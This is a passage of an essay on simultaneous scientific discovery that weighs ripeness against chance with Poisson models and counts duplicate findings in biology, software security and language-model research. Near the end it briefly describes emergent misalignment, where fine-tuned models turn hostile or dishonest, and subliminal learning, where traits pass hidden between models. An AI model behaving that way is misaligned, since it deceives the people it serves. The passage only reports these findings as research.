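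A new model only partly explains the reports on self-correction, however. The older GPT-3.5 showed the failure even more plainly than GPT-4, with its accuracy on CommonSenseQA nearly halving, so somebody could have run that test before GPT-4 existed. The other change by the autumn of 2023 was that several papers had claimed self-correction worked. Huang and colleagues examined four of the methods and found a problem with the evidence for each. Two relied on oracle labels. A third, multi-agent debate, had been compared unfairly with majority voting, and the fourth, Self-Refine, had used a poor prompt for the first answer. When Huang's group put the full instructions into that first prompt, the score rose to 81.8%, and self-correction then reduced it to 75.1%.

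A prominent claim is a particularly effective trigger because it gives everyone the same thing to test. Berglund's group and the Cambridge group also had a common influence, so it is not very surprising that two sceptical replies to one claim appeared in the same month. It is more impressive that the two replying groups both separated the model's own judgement from the outside check, and found that the earlier gains depended on the outside check.

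The sudden spread of ChatGPT may have prompted researchers to study training on model output. Martínez's group released its first preprint about three months after ChatGPT came out, when people had good reason to expect much more machine-written text online. This is only a plausible explanation, since researchers could have worried about the problem as soon as models began to write passable text.

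Triggers and deadlines both cause reports to cluster, but they affect a count of discoveries differently. If ICLR's deadline had been in December, the two September papers might have come out later, but the groups would still have had their results. If nobody had claimed that models could correct their own reasoning, groups might not have run the October 2023 tests for some time.

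## Ripeness and chance as explanations of multiple discovery

When a prominent claim or a new model prompts several groups to look for the same failure, the obvious explanation for the resulting cluster of reports is that the change made an unlikely discovery likely. Sociologists have explained multiples this way for about a century. But reports can also coincide when nothing has changed. If many people are searching for many things, some of them will find the same thing by luck, much as two people in a crowded room often share a birthday. The debate between these two explanations is largely about one short formula and what people have tried to infer from it.

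### The case for ripeness

Ogburn and Thomas's 1922 paper "Are Inventions Inevitable?" offered their list of multiples as evidence that inventions largely are inevitable. Two people independently making the same discovery is less surprising if discoveries depend mainly on what a whole culture already knows, which many people can draw on, than if each depends on one exceptional mind. Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, compared the growth of culture to compound interest, because new inventions join the existing stock and the size of the stock affects how often further inventions come. On this account, an invention that was impossible in one century because some of its parts were missing may have dozens of potential inventors in the next.

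Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, drew the stronger conclusion that even singletons are potential multiples, usually forestalled because someone else published first. Abandoned projects rarely leave a record, but there is other evidence of forestalling. Merton quotes followers of the French social theorist Saint-Simon, who complained in the late 1820s that scientists were haunted by the thought of a competitor working in the same field. By the 1950s, the American Bio-Sciences Information Exchange had the explicit function of sparing researchers the distress of finishing a manuscript and then learning that somebody else had done the work. Forestalling must have been common enough for people to want protection from it, but neither example shows how common it was.

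In mathematics, Kuratowski's theorem states which networks can be drawn on a flat sheet without any lines crossing. Whitty (2014), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, notes that two Americans, Orrin Frink and Paul Smith, also found it but reduced their result to a one-line abstract in a journal. Mathematicians in Moscow and Vienna knew the theorem too. Without that abstract and inquiries in Moscow and Vienna, the theorem would appear to have been discovered only once.

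Merton also had to explain what great scientists contribute if their discoveries would have come anyway. He answered that a great scientist makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many less talented people to make. As evidence, he pointed out that undoubted geniuses took part in many multiples. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because somebody who makes fifty discoveries has fifty chances to make the same discovery as another scientist. A genius would therefore accumulate multiples even if each discovery was no more likely than average to have a second finder.

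### What it means for a discovery to be ripe

A discovery is ripe at a given time if two or more groups, unaware of each other's results, would probably make it within some short period starting then. "Probably" can mean a chance of more than 50%, and anyone who calls a discovery ripe should say how long the period is. The groups are assumed to be unaware of each other's results because publication usually stops the others, so a discovery would otherwise stop being ripe whenever the first group published quickly.

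To call a discovery inevitable is to say that somebody will make it sooner or later, which is a much weaker claim than calling it ripe. One example is the classification of semiregular tilings, the patterns in which regular polygons of different kinds cover a flat surface and meet in the same way at every corner. According to Whitty, Kepler published it in 1619, and at least three people found it again: Paul Robin in 1887, the mathematician Duncan Sommerville in 1905 and the entomologist Alfredo Andreini in 1907. After four people found it, it is hard to believe that the classification would have stayed unknown for ever. But the first known rediscovery came more than 250 years after Kepler published.

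Whether a discovery is inevitable depends on how many people are trying to make it. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of groups working on a problem to avoid duplication, a discovery that had seemed inevitable might become "anything but". He thought each kind of problem had a best amount of duplication, beyond which another group would add little, but said he did not know how to calculate it.

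It helps to separate two things that make a discovery ripe. Let n be the number of attempts that groups make in the period and p the chance that any one attempt succeeds. The expected number of finders, μ, is then

μ = n · p

Ease corresponds to a high p, and popularity roughly to a high n. Three attempts with a 60% chance of success each give μ = 1.8, as do 300 attempts with a 0.6% chance each. Neither ease nor popularity is enough alone. Asking a model to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" takes a few seconds, but for several years nobody is known to have found the failure, because hardly anyone had a reason to try.

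Even in a popular field, simultaneous discovery can be unlikely if the problem is hard. In the late 1970s many mathematicians were working on the colouring of networks, and two groups made the same conjecture about such colourings at about the same time, around 1977. It was not proved until 1998, when Tom Fowler, a doctoral student, found a long and difficult proof using methods that few people had mastered. Whitty thinks a simultaneous proof that year must have been very unlikely. The field was ripe for the conjecture but not for its proof, so it makes little sense to call a whole research area ripe.

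### Finding prerequisites without hindsight

A prerequisite is anything that the discoverers needed and could not have had much earlier. It may be knowledge, a tool, data, or a question that enough people have begun to ask. Even strong demand for an answer is not enough without the means to find it. Seventeenth-century sailors badly needed a way to determine longitude at sea, and Merton used this need to explain why astronomers concentrated on the motion of the Moon. But as *Classics in Historiography of Science* points out, Newton's lunar theory also required the mechanics of his *Principia*, and the accuracy of astronomical measurements still limited it.

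Mathematics is a good place to look for prerequisites because a proof shows what it relies on. Whitty describes several multiples that depended on an "unlocking idea", his term for an earlier result that opened the way for others.

| Unlocking idea | Multiple that followed | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann's paper of 1859 | Two proofs of the Prime Number Theorem in 1896 | 37 years |
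| Marcus and Newman's weaker result on permanents, about 1960 | Two proofs of a conjecture by van der Waerden, about 1980 | 20 years |
| Kleidman's classification theorem of 1987 | Three proofs of a property of algebraic structures called Moufang loops, about 2003 | 16 years |
| A breakthrough by Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım in 2005 | Advances by Zhang and by Maynard on small gaps between primes in 2013 | 8 years |

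Nobody proved the Prime Number Theorem for 37 years after Riemann's 1859 paper, and then two people proved it in the same year. The paper may have made the theorem inevitable, as Whitty says, but it can't have made it ripe in 1859. Either another prerequisite arrived in the meantime or each attempt had only a small chance of success. Someone who knew only Riemann's idea could have predicted a proof, but would have been badly wrong about when it would come.

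Having a use for a result can also be a prerequisite. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott separately proved a theorem about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Most of it was already in a book Camille Jordan published in 1870. Whitty quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron's suggestion that people had overlooked Jordan's work because the theorem was not much use until they could combine it with a vast classification of finite groups that others were then completing.

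Explanations based on ripeness are prone to hindsight. Every discovery uses something that came before it, so a historian who starts from the discovery can always find an earlier event, call it the prerequisite and declare that the time was ripe. A claim of ripeness therefore needs a test that could show it to be wrong. One test is to list what the finders used, from their methods and notes, and find when each item became available to other people. If everything had been available for decades, its availability does not explain the timing of the discovery, and the historian should ask instead why people had no interest in the question.

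Another check is whether any group made the discovery without one of the items on the list. If so, that item was not a prerequisite. Historians can also look at other discoveries that needed the same things. If a new instrument made one discovery ripe, it should have made similar ones ripe too, and a historian should count those that nobody made as well as those that several people did. The best evidence is a prediction written beforehand, for example in a list of open problems with a note on what a solution would require. The van der Waerden conjecture dates from 1926, so at least the question clearly existed long before the answer.

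### The case of energy conservation

The best-known attempt to identify prerequisites is a 1959 paper by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn on the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but its total amount stays the same. Kuhn named twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the idea within a few decades, including James Joule in England, Robert Mayer and Hermann von Helmholtz in Germany, and Ludvig Colding in Denmark. According to *The Conservation of Energy* (Bowler and Morus, 2020), Kuhn attributed the coincidence to three factors: the concern with engines, the availability of conversion processes, and a philosophy of nature, popular in the German-speaking countries, which taught that all natural powers are fundamentally one.

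Conversion processes were experiments in which one power of nature produced another. They are good candidates for prerequisites because most can be dated. Volta invented the electric battery in 1800. In 1820 Hans Christian Oersted found that an electric current moves a magnetized needle, and a year later Michael Faraday made a wire carrying a current rotate around a magnet. Thomas Seebeck tried to produce magnetism from heat and instead found a way to produce electricity. By the 1840s William Grove could show in a lecture how light falling on a photographic plate set off a chemical reaction, which produced electricity, which produced magnetism, heat and motion. Nobody could have seen this demonstration in 1790, and anyone who did see it would naturally wonder whether something passed unchanged through the whole chain.

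However, historians who have studied the same case disagree about what the prerequisites were. Bowler and Morus think Kuhn's first two factors are one, a preoccupation with getting work out of nature as efficiently as possible. *Kuhn Revisited*, a July 2026 conference paper, extends the twelve pioneers to twenty and arrives at an appreciably different set of factors. These include the spread of the view that heat is a motion of molecules, which let people apply a conservation principle already familiar from mechanics, and research on batteries, together with measurements of how much heat corresponds to how much motion. Historians have not settled the list even with 180 years of hindsight, so a claim that some recent discovery was ripe deserves a good deal of caution.

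*Kuhn Revisited* also casts doubt on whether the pioneers worked independently. Nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work, and Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much more widely known than historians had thought. Mayer and Helmholtz were also both reacting to a muddled argument by the chemist Justus von Liebig about the force that supposedly keeps organisms alive. A shared stimulus is compatible with independence but makes the coincidence less surprising, as with the two laboratories that read the same paper.

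It is also doubtful whether they found the same thing. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot, another of Kuhn's twelve, explained the steam engine by analogy with a water mill. Heat does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, just as water does work by falling, and in his published account none of the heat is lost on the way. Joule concluded instead that heat and motion turn into each other. In an experiment he reported in 1845, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in a container of water, which warmed the water. He calculated that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much motion as an 890-pound weight acquires in falling one foot.

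Observing that heat disappears when an engine does work would support Joule's claim and count against the one Carnot had published. Under the test applied earlier to the reversal curse papers, two claims are one discovery if the same observation would refute both, so these two claims are rivals. Carnot's later change of mind, in unpublished notes, is a better reason for including him. Wisniak considers the evidence "ripe enough" by the 1840s, but says that only four scientists publicly announced the principle and that even they put it in different forms.

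Kuhn saw the problem himself. In a passage that Whitty quotes, he wrote that we see "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation" but the rapid and often disorderly appearance of the elements from which others soon put the theory together. This limits how far his paper supports ripeness as an explanation. It supports the idea that a change in circumstances made certain results likely in a certain period, but if those results were different pieces of a theory that nobody yet had, they are at best several discoveries with some prerequisites in common. Bowler and Morus go further and ask whether a theoretical generalization can be discovered at all, in the way that William Herschel discovered Uranus.

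### A thousand apples

If luck alone could produce multiple discoveries, ripeness would not be needed to explain them. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in formulas for sums of powers, appeared in print in Japan in 1712, in the work of Takakazu Seki, and in Switzerland in 1713, in that of Jacob Bernoulli. Whitty cites a study by Wimmer-Zagier and Zagier, who examined possible links between the two countries and concluded that the discoveries were independent. They also thought the numbers too specific to be the inevitable result of any general trend. The spirit of the times is a poor explanation for this case, because the two men shared little beyond the period in which they lived. Both had died before their work appeared, so the one-year gap is partly an accident of publishing.

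The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated how luck produces multiples. Suppose 1,000 people each choose at random from 1,000 apples, and more than one person can choose the same apple. About 368 apples will have no taker, 368 will have one, 184 will have two and 80 will have three or more. So 264 of the 632 apples chosen (about 42%) are multiples, even though no apple was riper than any other. An even larger proportion of the people, 632 of the 1,000, chose an apple that somebody else also chose.

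To see where these numbers come from, take one apple. Each of n people has a chance p of choosing it, and nobody's choice affects anybody else's. The probability that exactly k people choose it is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The expression in square brackets is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. The next factor is the probability that all k of them choose the apple, and the last is the probability that everybody else chooses a different one. When n is large and p is small, the result depends almost entirely on the product μ = n · p, and the formula becomes

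P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

This is the Poisson distribution. P(k) is the probability that exactly k groups make a given discovery in a given period, and μ is the expected number of groups that do. The constant e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! defined as 1.

In Price's example n is 1,000 and p is 1/1,000, so μ is 1. Then P(0) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, P(1) is the same, and P(2) is half as large. That leaves about 0.080 for three or more. (The chance that a rare phrase disappears when one model learns from another's sentences, in the example of training on model output, was the same calculation with k = 0.)

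The outcome changes quickly with μ.

| Expected number of finders (μ) | Nobody | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 30.3% | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 27.1% | 32.3% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 8.4% | 87.5% |

### What Simonton inferred from the model

In 1978 and 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton applied the Poisson distribution to historical lists of multiple discoveries, which he sorted by grade, the number of independent discoverers. In such lists, pairs are much more common than triples, triples are more common than quadruples, and larger groups are rare. A Poisson distribution with a mean (μ) of around 1 produces this pattern.

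The ratio of triples to pairs shows how much it reveals about μ. Dividing P(3) by P(2) gives

P(3) / P(2) = μ / 3

so pairs outnumber triples only if μ is below 3. If pairs are three times as common as triples, μ is 1.

Simonton took this as evidence against a strong version of the spirit-of-the-times explanation, in which the state of knowledge makes it practically certain that somebody will make a discovery when its moment comes. This requires a high μ, with enough capable people working on the discovery to make failure very unlikely. With μ = 5, the chance of a miss is only 0.7%, but triples would outnumber pairs, quadruples would outnumber triples, and singletons would be rare. The lists look nothing like that. If μ is about 1, more than a third of the discoveries that could have been made in a period were missed, and singletons outnumber multiples. Luck would then produce plenty of both,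 so there would be no need to treat singletons as disguised multiples.

The model also does not depend on genius. It assumes that every attempt has the same small chance of success, and that assumption alone produces the observed mixture of double and triple discoveries. Explaining so much with one number makes the model attractive but also suspect, since discoveries differ in difficulty and scientists read each other's work.

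### Objections to the chance model

An obvious weakness is that the lists cover only part of the distribution. Nobody compiles lists of singletons for comparison, and discoveries that nobody made, which Simonton called "nulltons", are by definition missing from the historical record. The formula is therefore fitted only to the multiples, and the numbers of singletons and nulltons in the table are calculated from it. Price could count the apples that nobody chose, but it is much less clear what it would mean to count the discoveries that people could have made in 1850 and didn't.

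In 1983 the sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that the model ignores communication. In Price's example, one person's choice has no effect on anyone else's, whereas scientists who hear of a discovery usually stop looking for it. Brannigan and Wanner argued that a version with negative contagion, in which each discovery makes a repeat of it less likely, fitted the historical data better.

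A small example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose groups would make a discovery at an average rate of λ per year if they heard nothing, and that news of the first discovery reaches everyone after a delay of d years and stops them all. The probability that a second group makes the discovery in time is

P(multiple) = 1 − e^(−λd)

If λ is 2 and the news takes a month, this comes to about 15%. The other 85% would be recorded as singletons, although without the news there would have been a 59% chance of two or more finders within a year. Merton had this situation in mind when he said that publication had forestalled the other finders. A historian would be wrong to conclude from the small number of multiples in such a field that its discoveries were not ripe.

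If λ is only 0.2, the first discovery takes five years on average. If the news then takes ten months to spread, the product λd is the same as before, and the chance of a multiple is again 15%. But the chance that two or more groups would make this discovery within any one year, if they didn't hear of each other, is below 2%. Multiples are equally frequent in a field where discoveries are ripe and in a field where they are not, so telling the two apart requires knowing how fast news travelled.

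Simonton responded to the objection in 1986 with computer simulations of discovery. He began with the simple chance mechanism and added complications, including the communication of successes and failures and differences in the probability of success. The models all produced the same distribution of grades, but they gave different numbers for the possible discoveries that nobody would make. The chance model can therefore still fit the grades when scientists talk to each other. But a good fit cannot show which model is right, and the models can't be compared on the number of missed discoveries because the historical record does not contain it.

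Differences in μ between discoveries also bias the estimate, because discoveries with a high μ are more likely to become multiples. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have μ = 0.2 and the other half have μ = 1.8, so that the average is 1. About 97% of the multiples would then come from the second half. Someone who estimated μ from the ratio of triples to pairs would get 1.7 and take this as typical of all discoveries. They would also underestimate the share of discoveries that everyone missed. The true share in this example is 49%.

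Finally, several critics, including the economist Jacob Schmookler and the historian of technology Edward Constant, have questioned whether the entries in such lists are the same discovery or only related ones under a common name. The economist Don Patinkin proposed crediting a scientist with a discovery only if it was the central message of the work. Under that rule, a researcher who noted a result in passing, as one check among several, would not count as a discoverer.

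A list full of such errors can still fit the formula. The sum of independent Poisson counts also follows a Poisson distribution, with a μ equal to the sum of theirs. Suppose a historian treats three related discoveries as one, and each has μ = 0.5. The merged entry has μ = 1.5, which raises the chance of a multiple from 9% for each separate discovery to 44%. The merged entry still fits the distribution, so a good fit does not answer Kuhn's doubt about energy conservation.

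A reasonable reply to the charge of merging is that one discovery can replace another without being identical to it. If other scientists could have built on either with the same success, losing one would have set them back little, and for many purposes that is what matters. But this has to be shown in each case. Someone who wanted to know how much motion is equivalent to a given amount of heat could have used Joule's number, but Carnot's book of 1824 would not have helped them.

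### How far the two accounts conflict

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once ripeness has a definition. If a discovery is ripe when two or more groups would probably make it within a given period, the Poisson formula states how large μ has to be. The probability of at least two finders is

P(k ≥ 2) = 1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ)

and this passes one half when μ is about 1.7. So a high μ is one way of saying that a discovery is ripe. The chance model takes μ as given and works out how many finders to expect. Ogburn, Merton and Kuhn were trying to explain why μ is high for some discoveries at some times and close to zero for others. Price's apples have no history, and the example leaves out how they got into the basket or why 1,000 people turned up.

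Using both accounts also helps avoid mistakes that people might make with only one. A discovery with μ = 1.7 is ripe by this definition, but there is an 18% chance that nobody makes it in the period and a 31% chance that only one group does, so a singleton may have been ripe. A discovery with μ = 0.5 still becomes a multiple 9% of the time, so some multiples were not ripe. The formula also quantifies Merton's worry about cutting duplication. If funders halve the number of attempts and μ falls from 2 to 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery rises from 14% to 37%. Reducing μ from 4 to 3 raises it only from 2% to 5%.

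The accounts do conflict in their strong forms. If every discovery were practically certain once the time was ripe, μ would be high everywhere. Simonton was right that the lists don't fit this, unless publication usually stops others from making the same discovery independently. On a strong chance account, μ hardly changes with circumstances, and coincidences in time need no explanation. That is hard to believe of Grove's demonstration, which required devices that did not exist fifty years earlier, or of the O'Nan–Scott theorem, most of which was already in a book but went unused until somebody needed it.

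Timing should be the best evidence for deciding between ripeness and chance, but news distorts it too. If μ is constant and two groups make the same discovery at random moments in a span of 50 years, the probability that they do so within a year of each other is only about 4%. Frequent near-ties would therefore suggest that something had raised the rate at that moment. But once a result is widely known, nobody can make it independently again, so any multiples will be close together even in a field where μ never changes.

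Collecting more examples of nearly simultaneous discoveries, however striking, will therefore not settle whether ripeness or chance explains them. It is more useful to estimate the share of all discoveries that more than one person or group made independently, which requires a sample that was not chosen because it contained such cases.

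## How often independent discovery has been counted

Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples in 1922, but nobody knows how many discoveries had only one finder. The famous lists don't include the total number of discoveries, so they can't be used to calculate how often multiples occur. Suppose historians find 20 multiples in each of two fields. If scientists made 50 discoveries in one field and 2,000 in the other, multiples would make up 40% of discoveries in the first and 1% in the second, even though the two lists are equally long.

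Multiples are also easier to remember than singletons, because two finders may quarrel over priority and discoveries that attract several groups tend to be important. A discovery counts as a singleton until somebody identifies a second finder, so any incomplete search records some multiples as singletons. Singletons are sometimes mistaken for multiples too, as nearly happened with the Twitter thread on glitch tokens, but people are more likely to check a claim to be a second finder than to search for an unknown rival.

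### Counts from science

One way to estimate how often independent discovery happens is to ask scientists about all their work, including the work nobody duplicated. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. He reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60% said another scientist had published a discovery of theirs before they did at least once in their careers. About a third worried that it would happen to their current work.

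The career figure makes duplication look more common than it is, since most scientists work on many projects. Clancy's review of this research, *How common is independent discovery?*, points to a more useful answer from the same survey. Only 1.2% of respondents said somebody had already anticipated their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the chance of being anticipated was about 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist would have a 63% chance of being anticipated at least once in 39 projects, so both answers could be true of the same scientists.

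Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used database records rather than scientists' memories. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require these scientists to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it hidden until about the time the paper comes out, usually two to six months after the upload. Hill and Stein looked for cases in which two teams uploaded the same structure before the bank had released either version, and they called these cases races.

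They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of the 67,297 projects in their sample, or about 5%. If each race counts as one discovery, and so does each project outside a race, about 2.5% of the discoveries were multiples. Both percentages are far lower than the one for Price's apples, where 42% of those chosen had more than one taker.

Being scooped was also far rarer than the scientists believed. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 scientists with papers linked to the data bank. On average, they put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, but the measured figure was 3%. This is a good reason to be wary when researchers say that somebody else was about to publish the same finding.

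The design leaves out teams that were scooped earlier in the project. Hill and Stein examined some of these separately, using the date each team collected its experimental data. Teams scooped before uploading often changed direction, adding structures to their paper or writing more about what the protein does. A search of journals would also have missed some of the teams scooped later, because about 15% of scooped projects never led to a publication. Structural biology is also unusual because each question has one right answer, so it is easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing.

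The average is a few per cent, but discoveries differ widely. According to Clancy, papers on proteins that several teams had solved received 26 citations within five years, against 17 for the others. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about a structure before starting on it to predict how many citations it would receive, and found that many more teams worked on the more promising structures. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else making a discovery stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else makes it within 20 years. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for an important idea, that chance falls to 12%. He thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

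Michaël Bikard's *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge* (2013) introduced an automated method for listing simultaneous discoveries. It looks for pairs of papers that other papers repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets, on the theory that authors do this when both deserve credit for one finding. Bikard's own account of the method, *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* (INSEAD Knowledge), describes a public data set of 10,927 such pairs. Users can set their own standard for a true match with four measures: how often papers cite the two together, how similar their texts are, how many months apart they came out, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

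These pairs come from PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers, and the papers in them make up less than 0.1% of it, even if no paper belongs to more than one pair. Clancy points out that the method can only detect a pair if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text. Nobody has counted the papers that meet these conditions, so the rate of multiple discovery again can't be calculated.

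The method would also have trouble with the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* credited the first observation to Berglund's group alone, and if most later papers did the same, the two September reports would rarely be cited in the same brackets. Conversely, authors may cite two papers together because they cover the same topic, even if the papers report different discoveries.

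Other methods give different rates. Painter and colleagues, whose work Clancy summarizes, looked for new technical terms in papers on evolutionary medicine. Of 3,488 terms that stayed in use, 5.6% first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers may have had the same author. The United States patent office used to hold formal proceedings when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 such cases between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the successful patent applications from a period of similar length. A difference in what the methods can detect probably explains much of the gap, since patent applicants and paper authors are unlikely to differ by a factor of a hundred or more in how often they have the same idea.

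All these counts come from periods when news travelled freely, so publication may have kept many people from making the same discovery later. The First World War provides a partial test. Journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists cited work from the other side much less. If publication had been the main thing preventing duplicate discoveries, one might expect more of them once the two sides were cut off. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy also reviews, compared the titles of papers and found that those from the two sides became less similar each year until the war ended. Titles are a crude measure, and the war changed what scientists worked on. But isolation also removed the shared stimuli that lead separate groups to the same question, and this seems to have reduced overlap more than any delay in news increased it.

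### Counts from software security

Software companies have a practical reason to count duplicate discoveries. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider manipulate the computer running it. A government that knows of one must decide whether to keep it secret for spying or tell the company that makes the program so the company can fix it. Keeping it secret is more dangerous if others are likely to find it soon.

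Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, collected 2,679 records of serious vulnerabilities in four pieces of software. At least two parties had reported 340 of them, or 12.7%.

| Software | Years | Records | Records with a duplicate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
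| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

The count depended heavily on the companies' records. In the first version of the study, Herr and colleagues gave a combined rate of 19.6% for 2016. They had trusted the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, but many of these duplicates came from Google's automatic testing software, and others came from one person reporting the same flaw twice. After they checked the records by hand, no year had a rate above 16.3%.

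Errors in the other direction, where a duplicate goes uncounted, are harder to find. In April 2014 Neel Mehta of Google and the Finnish firm Codenomicon discovered the same flaw in OpenSSL, known as Heartbleed, within days of each other. It had been in the code for a little over two years. Heartbleed is one of the best-known duplicate discoveries in computer security, but OpenSSL's records credit only Mehta, so it is not one of the two duplicates in the table. The researchers had to infer OpenSSL duplicates from how the records joined two names, reading "and" as a collaboration and "&" as two independent discoveries.

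Some flaws also seem much easier to find than others. If every Chrome flaw had the same expected number of finders, μ, a duplicate rate of 10.8% would imply a μ of about 0.22 under the Poisson formula, and about 7% of the duplicated flaws would have three or more finders. The actual share was about 20%, so either a minority of flaws were easy to find or some stayed open to new reports for much longer than others. A single μ is therefore misleading even for flaws in one program.

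The most severe flaws seem to be duplicated less often, whereas in structural biology a promising protein attracts more teams. Bugcrowd, a company that organises rewards for finding flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades. The most severe flaws may be harder to find, and finders may prefer to sell them or keep them secret.

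### Why two studies of the same year disagree

Ablon and Bogart (2017) found a much lower rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study. They had records from a private group that finds vulnerabilities and writes exploits, the code used to attack them. They checked whether anyone else had discovered and disclosed the flaws underlying 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The median share of flaws that others had discovered and disclosed was 5.76% over one-year intervals and 0.87% over 90-day intervals. When they treated all 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%.

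The two studies counted different events in different populations. Herr's data cover reported flaws, and include a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, usually when a fix was released. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a group had kept secret, then waited for them to become known. They suggest that private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do, and use different techniques. Automatic testing, for example, often finds different flaws than a person reading the code does.

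Ablon and Bogart also had no access to other private collections, so they would have counted a flaw as having no second finder even if a foreign intelligence service had found it and kept quiet. Boeck objected in a blog post that nobody could know the true rate without access to the flaws that all the other groups held. BASIC, a security think tank, considered 5.7% too low because it left out important third parties. Both objections are persuasive. The RAND figure is best read as the rate at which secret flaws became public, and the rate at which anybody rediscovered them could be considerably higher.

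Even for a single collection, the yearly rate depends on how it is calculated. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit survives for 6.9 years on average before others discover and disclose the flaw it uses. If the risk is the same every year, this implies a chance of about 13% a year, more than twice their figure of 5.76%. The survival estimate uses only 127 of the exploits and excludes, for example, flaws that programmers removed by accident while rewriting the code. The 5.76% is the median of widely varying yearly values, so a few years with many rediscoveries would hardly affect it.

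Both data sets end by 2017, before language models became useful for finding flaws in code. Herr and colleagues counted two people as independent finders of a flaw even when both had used the same testing tool, and noted that a widely available tool makes rediscovery more likely. If many people now ask similar models to examine the same program, duplicate discoveries may well be more common than before.

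### What carries over to language model failures

A rate of independent discovery is hard to interpret without a time window and a rule for what counts as the same discovery. The RAND figures, for example, rise from under 1% to 40% as the window lengthens. A claim that "10% of language model failures are multiples" would likewise need to give the window in weeks.

Rates of independent discovery for software flaws and protein structures are hard to apply to language model failures. A software flaw has a location in the code, and if one fix removes the problem in both reports, the two finders probably found the same flaw. Two protein structures are similarly easy to compare. The reversal curse has no such location, and it had anywhere from one finder to more than four, depending on the definition. Someone counting language model failures could therefore get a high or low rate just by defining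 the failures broadly or narrowly.

The rate of recorded multiples also depends on how long the first discovery stays secret. The Protein Data Bank keeps structures private for months, and software companies often keep bug reports private until they have a fix, so a second finder has time to finish without hearing of the first. A preprint about a language model failure is usually public within days. This leaves less time for a second independent discovery, so fewer multiples would be recorded even if researchers had the same ideas just as often.

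Many language model failures are quick to test for. Somebody with access to a chatbot can try a strange prompt in seconds, while a structural biologist may spend years on a protein. More people may therefore stumble on the same failure, but most of them will never report it. Any count based on publications would miss the creator of TPPStreamerBot, for example, who was surprised by a glitch token but did not pursue it.

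### Failures with one known finder

Glitch tokens are the best-documented candidate for a singleton, because there is a record of who else came close. But the case would become a multiple if even one dated message showed that someone had tested a whole class of such tokens before Rumbelow and Watkins.

The failure went unnoticed for more than three years after OpenAI published the vocabulary. This delay shows that few people were looking in the right place during that time. It doesn't show that the failure was hard to find, or that it would have stayed hidden for years more without Rumbelow and Watkins, because circumstances can change quickly. Heartbleed went unreported for a little over two years, and then two parties found it within days of each other.

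Two more recent findings are worth testing as possible singletons. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, tends to behave badly in unrelated conversations. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through training data that seem unrelated to the trait, such as lists of numbers. Each finding has one well-known paper, but that is not enough to make it a singleton, because the reversal curse would also look like one to somebody who knew only the paper that named it.

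A search for second finders would have to look for the experiment rather than the name. For emergent misalignment, this means looking for papers from around the same time that describe fine-tuning a model on some kind of bad answer and mention, perhaps in an appendix, that it became hostile or dishonest elsewhere. Researchers could easily notice this by accident, since many groups fine-tune models and then run general tests on them. Subliminal learning seems harder to find by accident, because researchers have little reason to test a model for a trait that its training data never mention. If so, a thorough search is more likely to turn up a second finder for emergent misalignment than for subliminal learning.

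### A count that would settle the rate

None of the studies above counted language model failures. The multiples in this field are known largely because authors mentioned each other's work, so they are no more a fair sample than the 1922 list. A better starting point would be all the papers submitted to one conference in one year, including the rejected ones, because reviewers may reject a second report of a failure for lack of novelty. For example, the 7,304 submissions to ICLR 2024 would include a paper on the reversal curse.

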